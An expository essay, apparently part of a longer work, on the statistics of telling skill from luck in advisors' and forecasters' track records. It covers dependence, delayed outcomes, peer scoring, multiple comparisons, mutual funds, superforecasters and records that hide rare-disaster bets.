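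A client with only one advisor can get some of this benefit by writing down a simple benchmark forecast, such as the base rate, before each decision. But pairing doesn't help with luck that affects two advisors differently. If A always assumes interest rates will fall and B always assumes they will rise, the path of rates will determine who is right in most of their disagreements, and 20 shared events may still provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

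### Standard errors that allow for dependence

The client rarely knows r. Clustered standard errors avoid having to specify it. The client sorts the decisions into groups whose luck might be linked, adds up the deviations from the overall average within each group, and treats the G group totals as independent:

standard error = √[G/(G − 1) × sum of squared group totals] / n

Suppose an advisor is right on 12 of 20 calls, and the calls come in five groups of four with 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 correct. The average is 2.4 correct per group, so the groups deviate from it by 1.6, 1.6, 0.6, −1.4 and −2.4. The formula gives a standard error of 20 percentage points, about the same as for six independent calls. If the client treated all 20 calls as independent, the standard error would be 11 points.

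That standard error comes from only five totals, so it is very noisy. If the groups happen to have similar totals, it will be far too small. With the ordinary cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, the false positive rate is about 12 percent instead of 5, even if the groups are equally large and their totals follow a normal distribution. Raising the cutoff to 2.78, the value from the t-distribution for five groups, corrects this but makes skill harder to detect. The higher cutoff may still be too low if one group is much larger than the rest. The method fails with a single group, because deviations from the average always add up to zero and the standard error therefore comes out as zero. A client whose advisor has applied one worldview to one long boom cannot learn from that record how much luck the boom contributed.

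The client also has to choose the groups. If the same shock affects more than one group, the standard error will still be too small. A client who regroups the decisions after seeing the results can make almost any record look significant.

Overlapping outcomes can't be divided cleanly into groups. Autocorrelation-robust standard errors handle them by estimating how strongly each outcome is correlated with earlier ones and adding these correlations to the variance. The best-known version, Newey–West, gives less weight to correlations across longer gaps and none to those beyond a chosen limit. In the example with five-year results, overlap makes the variance of a long record's average five times as large as it would be if the outcomes were independent. With a limit of four years, Newey–West makes it only 3.4 times as large, even if the client knows every correlation exactly, so the standard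 error is 18 percent too small. A longer limit reduces this error but requires estimating more correlations from the same short record.

### Waiting for outcomes

When outcomes are delayed, the usable record is the number of decisions made minus the number still unresolved. If an advisor makes ten decisions a year and each takes five years to resolve, 50 are unresolved at any time from year five on. The client has no outcomes after five years and 50 out of 100 after ten. Reaching 153 outcomes takes a little over 20 years, instead of a little over 15 without the delay.

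Forecasting tournaments avoid most of this wait by asking questions that resolve soon. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that an organiser with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2 percent. They note that this isn't possible when questions take many years to resolve, as strategic ones often do.

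The outcomes that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that 60 percent of an advisor's recommendations succeed, but failures become obvious after one year and successes only after four. At ten recommendations a year, the client will have seen 6 successes and 16 failures after five years, a success rate of 27 percent. The rate rises to 50 percent after ten years and 56 percent after twenty. If successes show up first, the early rate is too high instead. Forecasts of whether something will happen before a deadline have a similar problem, because a "yes" can arrive at any time but a "no" arrives only at the deadline.

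The remedy is to count a decision only once it is old enough for either result to have appeared. In the example, this means ignoring everything from the last four years, including the failures already known. After five years that leaves ten decisions, of which six on average will have succeeded. The client gets the right rate on average, but from a much smaller record. Waiting also matters if the advisor is better at short-term questions than at long-term ones, because a record of quick outcomes would not measure skill at the long-term ones.

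By the time slow outcomes arrive, the advisor's skill may have changed. People learn or fall behind, methods that worked under one government can fail under the next, and the maker of an AI advisor may replace the model before its first outcomes are in. One response is to give older outcomes less weight. If each year counts 80 percent as much as the year after it, even an endless record is equivalent to only (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 equally weighted years. For an advisor who makes ten decisions a year, that is 90 decisions, too few to detect a 60 percent success rate reliably. At 90 percent, the record is equivalent to 19 years, or 190 decisions, but the estimate relies more on old results.

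Weighting cannot make up for the delay. With a five-year wait, the newest outcome reflects the advisor's skill five years ago. If skill in one year has a correlation of 0.9 with skill in the next, and the correlation falls by the same factor each further year, the correlation over five years is 0.59. Even if we knew exactly how skilled the advisor was five years ago, that would explain only about a third of the variation in present skill.

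### Scoring forecasters against their peers

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to assess forecasters before questions resolve, which are to give them short reasoning tests and to compare their forecasts with those of their peers. Peer comparison can work because the outcome is a very noisy standard for judging a probability. An event with a true probability of 50 percent always ends up at 0 or 100, while an informed crowd might put it at 45 or 55.

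The earlier identity for the Brier score has a counterpart for references other than the outcome. If a reference R equals the true probability p on average, the squared distance between R and a forecast q averages

(q − p)² + variance of R

Only the second term depends on the reference, and it is the same for every forecaster. If a crowd's estimate is typically off by ten points, its variance is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the outcome of an even bet. Detecting a forecaster who is ten points off on even bets would then take about 25 questions instead of 620. A crowd estimate made in advance also leaves out shocks that nobody foresaw, which removes much of the correlation between outcomes.

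These figures assume that the crowd's errors average out to zero and are independent across questions, but real crowds do worse. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected geopolitical forecasts for US intelligence agencies. Its reference was the crowd's average forecast m, pushed away from 50 percent by the formula m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), so that an average of 70 percent becomes 84 percent. Averages tend to be too cautious because each forecaster has only some of the available information.

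The researchers tried to pick the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs, using up to 30 questions. Each pair had at least 60 questions in common, and the researchers checked each choice against actual results on 30 other questions. Because those results were noisy, they corrected for the chance that the check had picked the wrong forecaster. With 30 questions, scoring against the crowd identified the better forecaster about 73 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent for scoring against real outcomes. Scoring against the crowd was slightly more accurate for the first four questions. After that, additional questions improved outcome scoring more, which suggests that the crowd had some bias that averaging couldn't remove.

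Even so, 73 percent is a useful result for a score available on the day the forecasts come in. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) also found a fairly close relation between peer scores and accuracy. Its "expected Brier score" averages the scores a forecast would get under each possible outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. In the paper's example, a doctoral student gives himself a 15 percent chance of finishing his dissertation by the end of 2022, and experts give him 25 percent. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, his forecast would score 1.445 if he finished and 0.045 if he didn't, so the expected score is 0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395. On a shared set of questions, this score ranks forecasters exactly as their squared distance from the crowd would.

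Among the 175 people who completed all five rounds of the study, expected and actual scores correlated at 0.66. Expected scores on one set of questions predicted accuracy on another set almost as well as actual scores did. Expected scores were most useful for identifying people who made large errors. They were less useful for separating good forecasters from very good ones, which is what a client choosing between two respected advisors needs to do.

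### When the whole group is wrong

Scoring forecasters against their peers rewards agreement, which is good evidence of accuracy only under certain conditions. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) defends inferring competence from agreement when people's estimates are independent and unbiased. Suppose instead that a crowd says 70 percent for events that happen half the time. A forecaster who also says 70 gets a perfect peer score of 0, while one who correctly says 50 is penalised 0.04 on every question. Scored against outcomes, the second forecaster would have the better average, 0.25 against 0.29. Adding questions to the peer scoring would only strengthen the apparent evidence for the less accurate forecaster.

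A large crowd does not prevent this. The formula for effective sample size applies to people as well as outcomes, so 100 forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about five independent ones. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* describes a related problem, that the ignorant majority can drown out the experts on questions that require specialised knowledge.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, compared five peer-scoring methods on 14 sets of forecasts. Two score each forecast against an estimate of the truth built from the forecasts themselves. The other three measure how closely a person's answers track other people's, after correcting for chance agreement. On the whole, all five identified better forecasters. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, the top 5 percent by peer score averaged about 0.30, compared with about 0.45 for everyone. Gains were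 small in the competition where each person made fewer than 40 forecasts, because peer scores also need a reasonably long record.

The results varied with how often the majority was right. In one data set, it was right on 76 percent of the questions, and averaging only the forecasters with the best peer scores improved the combined Brier score from 0.35 to between 0.11 and 0.13. In another, 20 people answered 90 questions and the majority was right on 62 percent. Averaging the ten people with the best peer scores gave a combined score of 0.52 to 0.54, worse than the 0.47 from averaging everyone and the 0.50 from answering 50 percent every time. The client couldn't have known in advance which kind of data set it had. Wang and colleagues advise particular caution when forecasters confer first, or when they are machine predictors built from similar data and methods.

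Forecasters who know about the scoring can also coordinate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes reciprocal scoring, which pays members of one group according to how close their median forecast is to another group's. The paper warns that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

### WOMAC and the learned reference

One way to protect the reference from an ignorant majority is to use outcomes to decide which peers to trust. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, propose a scoring method for forecasting competitions that does this. The name stands for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd". To score one forecaster on one question, the organiser

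1. sets aside that forecaster and that question;
2. ranks the remaining forecasters by their accuracy on the other questions, using real outcomes;
3. averages the forecasts that the best of them, roughly the top 5 percent, made on the question set aside;
4. scores the forecaster by the squared distance from this average.

The organiser repeats this for every forecaster and question, and the lowest total wins. In an example from the paper, an event with a true probability of 5 percent happens after a good forecaster gave it 6 percent. The forecast's ordinary Brier score is 0.88, close to the worst possible, but its WOMAC score is 0.0004 if the best peers averaged 4 percent.

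Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a less noisy reference gives the best forecaster a higher chance of winning, so a competition can be as reliable with fewer questions. They tested WOMAC on 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions in a contest run by the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, and on 304 people and 58 questions from a US intelligence research competition. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions, scored everyone with and without WOMAC, and checked which scores better predicted ordinary Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC scores were better predictors in both data sets, though by less in the second, and in the blog contest the difference shrank as the number of questions grew. The paper plots the correlations but doesn't convert them into a number of questions saved, so it is hard to say how much shorter a record could be.

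The check against real outcomes on new questions makes this fairly good evidence that the method identifies skill rather than just rewarding conformity. But the method addresses only noise and not delay, since the organiser can't rank the peers until questions have resolved. It also needs many people to forecast the same events. Random subsets of 100 forecasters worked about as well as all 1,683, but a board may have only three advisors.

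WOMAC is also vulnerable to shared error. If the most accurate peers all read the same sources, their average will contain the same mistakes, and a forecaster who avoids those mistakes will score worse. If outcomes are correlated because one shock decides most of the questions, the top 5 percent may simply be the people whose worldview happened to suit it, and WOMAC then scores everyone else by their distance from that worldview. The paper's theory assumes that questions are independent and that forecasters' errors are independent once the truth is known. For questions that fall into clusters, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reference to each cluster. If the 50 questions in the blog contest fell into five equal clusters, the organiser would have ten outcomes for picking the best peers in each.

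## Why the best record among many advisors misleads

The tests so far assume that the client picked the advisor before seeing the record. In practice, clients often look through many records and pick the best. A guesser gets nine or more calls right out of ten only 1.1 percent of the time, so such a record is fairly strong evidence for an advisor chosen in advance. But among 100 guessers with ten decisions each, the chance that at least one does this well is

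1 − (1 − 11/1,024)^100 ≈ 0.66

The best of the 100 gets 8.75 right on average, and will average five out of the next ten.

Longer records reduce the problem slowly. A record of 153 decisions is enough to test a single advisor who is right 60 percent of the time, but over that many decisions the best of 100 guessers will also be right about 60 percent of the time. A 60 percent advisor competing against 99 guessers has only about an even chance of coming first.

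### Correcting for many comparisons

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of advisors tested. With 100 advisors and an overall limit of 5 percent, each advisor must pass a test that a guesser passes at most 0.05 percent of the time. This limits the family-wise error rate to 5 percent, where that rate is the chance of even one false positive. Even a perfect record of ten decisions fails this test, because a guesser gets all ten right 0.098 percent of the time.

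The Bonferroni correction makes skill much harder to detect. Detecting a 60 percent advisor with 80 percent power now takes 424 decisions instead of 153. With only 153, power falls to about 20 percent. The correction also ignores correlation between records, as *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (Harvey and Liu, 2020) points out. If many of the 100 advisors give the same advice, there are fewer than 100 separate chances for a lucky winner, and the correction is stricter than necessary.

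A client who hires several advisors may be willing to accept a few mistakes among them. Such a client can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the advisors who pass. In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg introduced a method for this that ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit. With 1,000 advisors and a permitted false discovery rate of 5 percent, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 10/1,000 × 5 percent, or 0.05 percent. The client finds the last advisor in the ranking who meets the limit for their rank and accepts everyone up to that point.

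To see what each approach costs, return to the pool in which 50 of 1,000 advisors are right 60 percent of the time and the rest guess, and give each advisor 153 decisions. The normal approximation gives these averages:

| Rule | Guessers who pass (of 950) | Skilled advisors who pass (of 50) | Guessers among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test for each advisor | 48 | 40 | 54% |
| False discovery rate of 20% | 6 | 25 | 20% |
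| False discovery rate of 5% | 0.6 | 11 | 5% |
| Bonferroni, overall limit of 5% | 0.05 | 4 | 1% |

The 5 percent test passes more guessers than skilled advisors, and each of the three stricter rules rejects at least half of the skilled advisors. The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Harvey and Liu propose a method for investors who consider hiring an unskilled manager, say, five times as bad as missing a skilled one. They assume a certain fraction of managers have skill, adjust the real returns so that the rest have an average edge of zero, and then resample the data many times to count both kinds of mistake.

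### The tournament that the best forecasters never won

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a forecasting tournament to find out how likely the winner is to be one of the best forecasters. The tournament had 300 contestants and 100 questions, ten at each of the true probabilities 5, 15, 25, ..., 95 percent. Contestants' typical errors, σ, were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. On each question, a contestant's forecast was the true probability plus or minus σ, with equal chances, and forecasts were cut off at 0 and 1. Errors were independent across questions and contestants. The contestant with the lowest total Brier score won.

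When Aldous compared contestants in pairs, one whose error was 5 percentage points smaller than a rival's scored better 73 to 78 percent of the time, and one whose error was 10 points smaller did so 87 to 92 percent of the time. But in the full tournament, the most accurate contestants never won, and the winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy.

The identity for the Brier score helps explain why. Ignoring the cutoffs at 0 and 1, a contestant's expected total over n questions is

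Σ p(1 − p) + nσ²

The first term is the same for everyone, so the expected gap between contestants A and B is n(σ_A² − σ_B²). With 100 questions and errors of 0.15 and 0.10, that is 1.25 points. The standard deviation of the gap due to luck is about 1.5 points, so the more accurate contestant should win about 80 percent of the time, close to the 78 percent in the simulation.

A contestant with error σ scores worse than a perfect forecaster by 100σ² on average, and luck makes this gap vary with a standard deviation of about 8.2σ. For an error of 0.1, the average gap is 1 point and the standard deviation is 0.82. Doubling the error quadruples the average gap but only doubles the standard deviation, so the smaller the error, the larger the effect of luck relative to the average gap.

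The most accurate contestants all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so together they have little more chance of winning than a single contestant would. About 100 contestants have errors between 0.05 and 0.15, and because their errors are independent, a few will be lucky by two standard deviations or more. A contestant who is lucky by 2 to 2.5 standard deviations scores best with an error between 0.08 and 0.10, which ranks about 80th to 100th in accuracy. By the same approximation, about 30 of the 300 contestants should beat a perfect forecaster.

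Asking more questions reduces the effect, but slowly. With 400 questions, the error in the winner's score would most likely be about half as large, and the typical winner would be around the 50th most accurate. Getting the typical winner into the top ten would take several thousand questions.

The paradox also depends on the field containing very accurate forecasters. When Aldous raised the range of errors, first to 0.05–0.35 and then to 0.1–0.4 and 0.15–0.45, the more accurate contestants soon became more likely to win, though the very best still won less often than one might expect. This fits the calculation above. If an error of about 0.1 is the most likely to win and everyone's error is larger, being more accurate always improves the chance of winning. The top ten finishers showed a similar pattern, so the problem isn't limited to first place.

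Aldous also tried letting the errors vary continuously instead of always equalling plus or minus σ, which made the effect stronger. In another variation, half the contestants always guessed too high and the other half too low. The near-best forecasters then tended to win if outcomes were balanced, but some of the biased contestants won if unusually many or few events happened.

He considers the model's assumption that errors are independent its most serious weakness. Real forecasters read much of the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. This reduces the number of separate chances for someone to get lucky, but a shared error that happens to match the outcomes can also put a whole group at the top. The simulation therefore shows that a tournament winner can be far from the best, but not how often this happens in real tournaments. Results can still be useful, since the 100th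 most accurate of 300 contestants is better than two-thirds of the field.

### Lucky and skilled mutual funds

Mutual funds offer one of the largest sets of comparable records, and researchers have used them to estimate how many apparent winners are lucky. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) studied 2,076 US equity funds from 1975 to 2006. They measured each fund's alpha, the part of its average return after costs that is not explained by its exposure to the market and three other common sources of return. They call a fund skilled if its true alpha is positive and unskilled if it is negative. The managers of a zero-alpha fund have just enough ability to cover its costs.

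The method doesn't require knowing in advance how common skill is. A zero-alpha fund's p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while the p-values of skilled and unskilled funds should be close to 0. Nearly all funds with p-values above 0.6 should therefore be zero-alpha funds, and about 40 percent of zero-alpha funds should fall in that range. If 30 percent of all funds have p-values above 0.6, the estimated zero-alpha share is 0.30/0.40, or 75 percent. In a two-sided test at the 20 percent level, a tenth of the zero-alpha funds will have significantly positive estimated alphas by luck. Subtracting these from all the funds with significantly positive estimates gives an estimate of the number of skilled funds.

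In the real data, 8.2 percent of funds appeared significantly good at that level, when luck alone would produce about 7.5 percent. Barras and colleagues estimated that 75.4 percent of funds had zero alpha, 24.0 percent were unskilled and 0.6 percent were skilled, with the skilled share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Skill was somewhat more common over shorter periods, with a skilled share of 2.4 percent when they treated each five-year record as a separate fund. At the 10 percent level, 5.9 percent of these records appeared significantly good, and Barras and colleagues attributed 3.6 percentage points, about six in ten of the apparent winners, to luck.

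Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argued that the method misses skilled funds when its tests have low power. It assumes that funds with real edges have p-values close to 0. If returns are noisy, many of these funds will have p-values above the threshold, and the method will count them as zero-alpha funds.

By a rough calculation, the method classifies about 65 percent of funds with a true alpha of 2 percent a year as zero-alpha. A typical fund's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percent, and common factors explain about 80 percent of the variance. Over 180 months, about the average length in the data, the standard error of alpha is therefore roughly 2 percentage points a year. A fund with a true alpha of 2 percent then has an expected t-statistic of only 1, and its p-value exceeds 0.5 about a third of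 the time. The method doubles the share of p-values above 0.5 to estimate the zero-alpha group, which gives the 65 percent. Simulations by Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou gave the same figure, and 90 percent for funds with an alpha of 1 percent.

Adding funds doesn't help, because the test of each fund stays just as weak. Longer records help, but slowly. For alphas of 1 percent, even 200 years of monthly data were too little for accurate estimates. In one simulation, 7.5 percent of funds had a true alpha of plus 1 percent, but the method found practically no skilled funds.

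Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replied to the critics in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*. They replicated the critics' results but found a much smaller bias with other parameter values that they considered reasonable. When they extended the data to 2018, the chance of misclassifying a fund with an alpha of 2 percent was 32 percent instead of 65 percent. They agree that users of the method should check how the data arise, especially when samples are small. The original study is therefore good evidence that few funds had large edges that lasted for decades, but weak evidence about edges of one or two percentage points, which could still matter to an investor.

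Researchers have also disagreed about whether any funds outperform at all. Kosowski and colleagues (2006) found that many do, while Fama and French (2010) found no advantage for active managers, although both used similar data and simulated what luck alone would produce. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated data in which they knew which funds had skill. The Fama–French method sometimes simulated even fewer months of returns for funds that already had short histories. Such small samples often produce huge t-statistics by chance, so the method overstates what luck can produce and misses real outperformance. The Kosowski method too often found outperformance where there was none. A corrected version of the Fama–French method gave evidence for outperformance that lay between the two original findings.

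### Superforecasters who stayed at the top

Some forecasters selected for their past results have continued to do well. Each year the Good Judgment Project moved the top 2 percent of its forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts they consulted disagreed about this policy. Some expected the lucky winners to fall back toward the average, and others expected past performance to predict future performance. In the second year, the averaged forecasts of five elite teams of 12 beat the sponsor's accuracy targets for the fourth year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters maintained high accuracy for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, instead of falling back toward the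 average.

Luck alone could not plausibly produce such results. They are also compatible with Aldous's simulation, because the project picked a group of good forecasters and didn't need to identify the best one. Aldous says his results call for some scrutiny of the assumption that a good tournament result is strong evidence of ability.

It is harder to tell how much of the later accuracy came from selection. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2 percent average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. At that correlation, we would expect them to average about 1.6 above it the following year, losing about a third of their lead. The superforecasters didn't show this decline, which suggests that something also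 improved their forecasting after selection.

The elite teams are a likely reason. Their members were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Being called superforecasters may also have motivated them. Tetlock and colleagues call it an open question how well they would have done without the label. To answer it, researchers would have to leave some of the top forecasters, chosen at random, in ordinary conditions.

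### Why a fresh record is stronger evidence

The superforecasters' later results are better evidence of skill than the results that got them selected. Anyone the project selected would have had a good first record, but being selected didn't guarantee a good second one. In the example with 100 guessers, the chance that someone gets at least nine out of ten is 66 percent, but the chance that the person the client picks does it again is 1.1 percent.

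If the client chooses one finalist and tests only that person's new decisions, the ordinary test needs no correction for the 100 advisors the client chose from, and 153 new decisions are again enough to test a 60 percent advisor. The client may still have picked a guesser and missed a better advisor, but a guesser will usually fail the new test. In principle, a client who knew how common skill was and had seen all 100 records could use Bayesian methods to allow for the selection, but a fresh record is useful even without that information.

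The best record is most misleading when the client sees only the winners. A firm might test hundreds of investment strategies on past data and present the best three. López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, prove that after this kind of search and selection, the false discovery rate cannot be determined from the original test results alone. The client would need to know more about the search or see how the strategies perform on data not used in it.

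A client can sometimes get a fresh record from old data by choosing advisors on earlier outcomes and testing them on later ones. Barras and colleagues did this with mutual funds. At the start of each year from 1980 to 2006, they formed a portfolio of funds with strong past results, using stricter cutoffs when they estimated that more of the apparent winners were lucky. The portfolio earned a statistically significant alpha of 1.45 percent a year and did better than buying the top tenth of funds. This suggests that past records contained some useful information about skill, even though the researchers could identify few skilled funds with confidence.

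A fresh record loses its advantage if the client again picks the best of many advisors. If 20 guessers reach the final and each takes a new test that a guesser has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The new outcomes also need to depend on different shocks from the earlier ones. An advisor who came first by assuming that interest rates would fall may pass the second test for the same reason if rates are still falling.

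## How advisors can shape their own records

Testing an advisor on new decisions corrects for the chance that the client picked someone who was just lucky. It helps much less if the advisor gives advice that nearly always looks good but occasionally fails badly, because the new record will probably look good too.

### Betting against rare disasters

Suppose the risk of war is 3 percent a year, and an advisor predicts every year that there will be no war. The advisor has a 54 percent chance (0.97^20) of being right twenty years in a row. That record is almost no evidence of skill, since anyone could have produced it by repeating the same prediction.

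Even a very useful advisor would be hard to recognise from twenty years of peace. If the advisor's diplomacy halved the annual risk of war from 3 to 1.5 percent, the chance of twenty peaceful years would rise from 54 to 74 percent, so seeing twenty peaceful years would multiply the odds that the advisor is skilled by only 1.36. Even if the advice made war impossible, it would take 99 peaceful years to produce evidence favouring skill by 20 to 1.

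Asking advisors for probabilities doesn't solve the problem quickly. In a peaceful year, an advisor who says 0 percent gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who correctly says 3 percent gets 0.0009. At a 3 percent annual risk, 54 percent of twenty-year contests pass without a war, and the correct advisor loses all of them. The log score gives the advisor who says 0 percent an infinite penalty when war comes, but until then that advisor leads on it too.

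### Matching a skilled manager's returns

An investment manager can build this kind of record on purpose and choose how good it looks. Foster and Young (2007) prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can match any series of nonnegative excess returns with probability at least 1 divided by the compound value of the series. Excess returns are returns above a benchmark, such as government bonds.

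The method is to sell insurance against unlikely events. To report an excess return of 10 percent on a fund of $100, the manager

1. puts the $100 in the benchmark asset;
2. sells 110 contracts that each pay $1 if, say, share prices fall sharply in a certain week, choosing a fall for which each contract sells for 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 cents;
3. adds the $10 from the sale to the fund, which now holds $110, just enough to pay the buyers if prices do fall that far;
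4. keeps the $110 if they don't, and loses everything if they do.

A fair price for the contract equals the probability of the payout, so the fund survives with probability 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. The average result is (1/1.1) × $110 = $100, so the manager has added nothing. Foster and Young show that the manager can choose contracts that make survival at least this likely.

The manager repeats this every year, and the survival probabilities multiply, so the chance of matching ten years of 10 percent returns is 1/1.1^10, or 38.6 percent. For ten years of 20 percent returns, it is 16 percent. The manager doesn't need to know how a skilled competitor earns the same returns. The record would look very convincing in an ordinary t-test, because returns that barely vary seem to contain almost no noise.

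Foster and Young point out that some managers sincerely believe they have outsmarted the market, and investors lose just as much money with them as with dishonest managers.

### Why changing the fees doesn't help

Hedge funds commonly charge 2 percent of assets a year and 20 percent of excess returns. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund when bonds pay 5 percent. Over ten years, a manager who really earns 10 percent above bonds would collect over $80 million in fees, while one who only mimics those returns can expect to collect over $40 million.

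They then examine four proposed reforms. A high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, doesn't stop the mimic, because the fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. Postponing the bonus for ten years doesn't work either. In their example, the bonus would be about $43 million if the fund survived. The paper calls this the expected value, but the figure leaves out the chance of collapse. Including it lowers the expected bonus to about $17 million, which is still a large reward for no skill. Making managers invest their own money in the fund costs the mimic nothing on average, because the bets are fair. Managers can also offset the stake with trades elsewhere.

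The fourth reform is a penalty for poor results. To make sure the manager can pay it, the client holds a deposit D until the end. Let M be the compound value of the excess returns, or 2.59 for ten years at 10 percent, and let F be the fee for achieving them. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and gained D(M − 1), so the contract is worth accepting only if

F > D(M − 1)

A mimic earns F with probability 1/M and loses D otherwise, so the contract is worth accepting if

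F/M > D(1 − 1/M)

Multiplying both sides of the second condition by M gives the first, so any penalty large enough to keep out mimics who care only about average earnings will keep out skilled managers too. A more cautious mimic might stay away, but could instead spread the risk by running several funds with independent bets.

Foster and Young conclude that investors cannot tell skilled managers from unskilled ones by track record alone. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the published version of their argument, extends this to every pay scheme based only on past returns. They propose that managers disclose their positions and strategies, so that investors can see which disasters would ruin the fund.

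### What carries over to policy advice

Policy advisors can also produce frequent small gains by risking rare large losses. Someone who recommends running down grain reserves or postponing flood defences saves the government money every year until a harvest fails or a river floods. The advice may look excellent for decades if the government judges it by annual savings, and the advisor may have changed jobs by the time the loss arrives.

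The exact probabilities don't carry over to political advice. Foster and Young's manager can set the reported return precisely because a market sells contracts on many events at known prices. Nobody quotes a price for the risk that an alliance will collapse, so an advisor can't choose a record and calculate the chance of achieving it. Political gains also don't compound the way investment returns do. Most importantly, a policy can fail gradually or partly, which gives the client some evidence before the worst happens.

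Disclosure may be easier in policy than in finance. A hedge fund has reasons to keep its trades secret, but a policy advisor usually has to explain a recommendation to get anyone to follow it. The client can ask which events would make the advice fail, how likely they are and how much they would cost, then compare the annual savings with the expected loss. But this requires the client to judge the advisor's reasoning, which a track record was supposed to make unnecessary. And if nobody knows whether the annual risk is 1 percent or 5 percent, the client will learn what could go wrong but not whether the advice was good.

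### A test that allows for hidden disasters

Investors who see only returns can still protect themselves by demanding a much longer record. In *A Markov Test for Alpha*, Foster, Stine and Young (2011) propose a test that is valid for any distribution of returns. It uses Markov's inequality, which implies that a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. If the chance were higher, those cases alone would bring the average above 1.

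The client subtracts the return on a safe asset from the fund's returns, removes the part that follows the stock market, and compounds what is left from a starting value of 1. If the manager has no skill, the final value averages at most 1. To keep the false positive rate to 5 percent, the client accepts the manager as skilled only if the final value is at least 20. Reaching 20 takes about 31 years at an excess return of 10 percent a year, and 61 years at 5 percent.

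A lower threshold would not be safe, because a mimic who aims for a twentyfold gain by selling fairly priced insurance succeeds exactly 5 percent of the time. The 99 years of peace in the war example come from the same calculation. A dollar bet on peace every year at fair odds grows by a factor of 1/0.97 a year, so it takes 99 years to become 20 dollars.

Foster and colleagues applied the Markov test to a hypothetical fund that holds the S&P 500 share index and adds 2 percent every six months by selling insurance. The fund's t-statistic was 17, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of skill, but the Markov test gave a p-value of 0.14. The researchers also tested the record of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, from 1976 to 2010. Its market-adjusted value grew 79-fold, which gave a p-value of 0.013.

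The test misses many skilled managers whose returns hide no risk of disaster. To make it more powerful, Foster and colleagues calculate what an investor would have earned by borrowing to buy more of the fund, after paying for insurance against losing everything. This lowers Berkshire's p-value to 0.00095. The method doesn't work for the invented fund, because there is no way to insure its returns. But Foster and colleagues picked Berkshire because it was famous for its results. Correcting for that selection from the 500 companies in the index raises the p-value to 0.475, so even Berkshire's record is not statistically significant.

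The client also has to fix the end date in advance. *A Martingale Test for Alpha* (2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used a related inequality that applies to the highest value a fund ever reaches. A manager can defeat that version of the test by changing the fund's exposure to the market, but can't defeat a test of the final value this way. In the researchers' example, a fund bets heavily on US shares from 1926 to mid-1968 and equally heavily against them until 2010. Its average exposure is zero, so the correction for market returns removes nothing, and by 1968 the fund appears to have grown 226-fold through skill.

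### Passing a test without knowing anything

Economists have similarly asked whether an expert who knows nothing can pass any test a client might use to judge probability forecasts. One obvious test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, about 20 percent of the days with a 20 percent forecast, and so on. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

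A weaker test, which compares only the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days, shows how this is possible. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a forecaster who keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, with rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. The forecaster says 100 percent when the total is negative, 0 percent when it is positive and 50 percent when it is zero. The first outcome moves the total to 0.5 or -0.5, and each later outcome either leaves it unchanged or moves it to the other value. After 100 days, the average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the next day's weather.

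Full calibration is harder because the client checks each forecast value separately. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, it could in principle rain after every forecast below 50 percent and stay dry after every other one. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing partly at random, for example between two nearby values, so that the weather cannot depend on the exact forecast.

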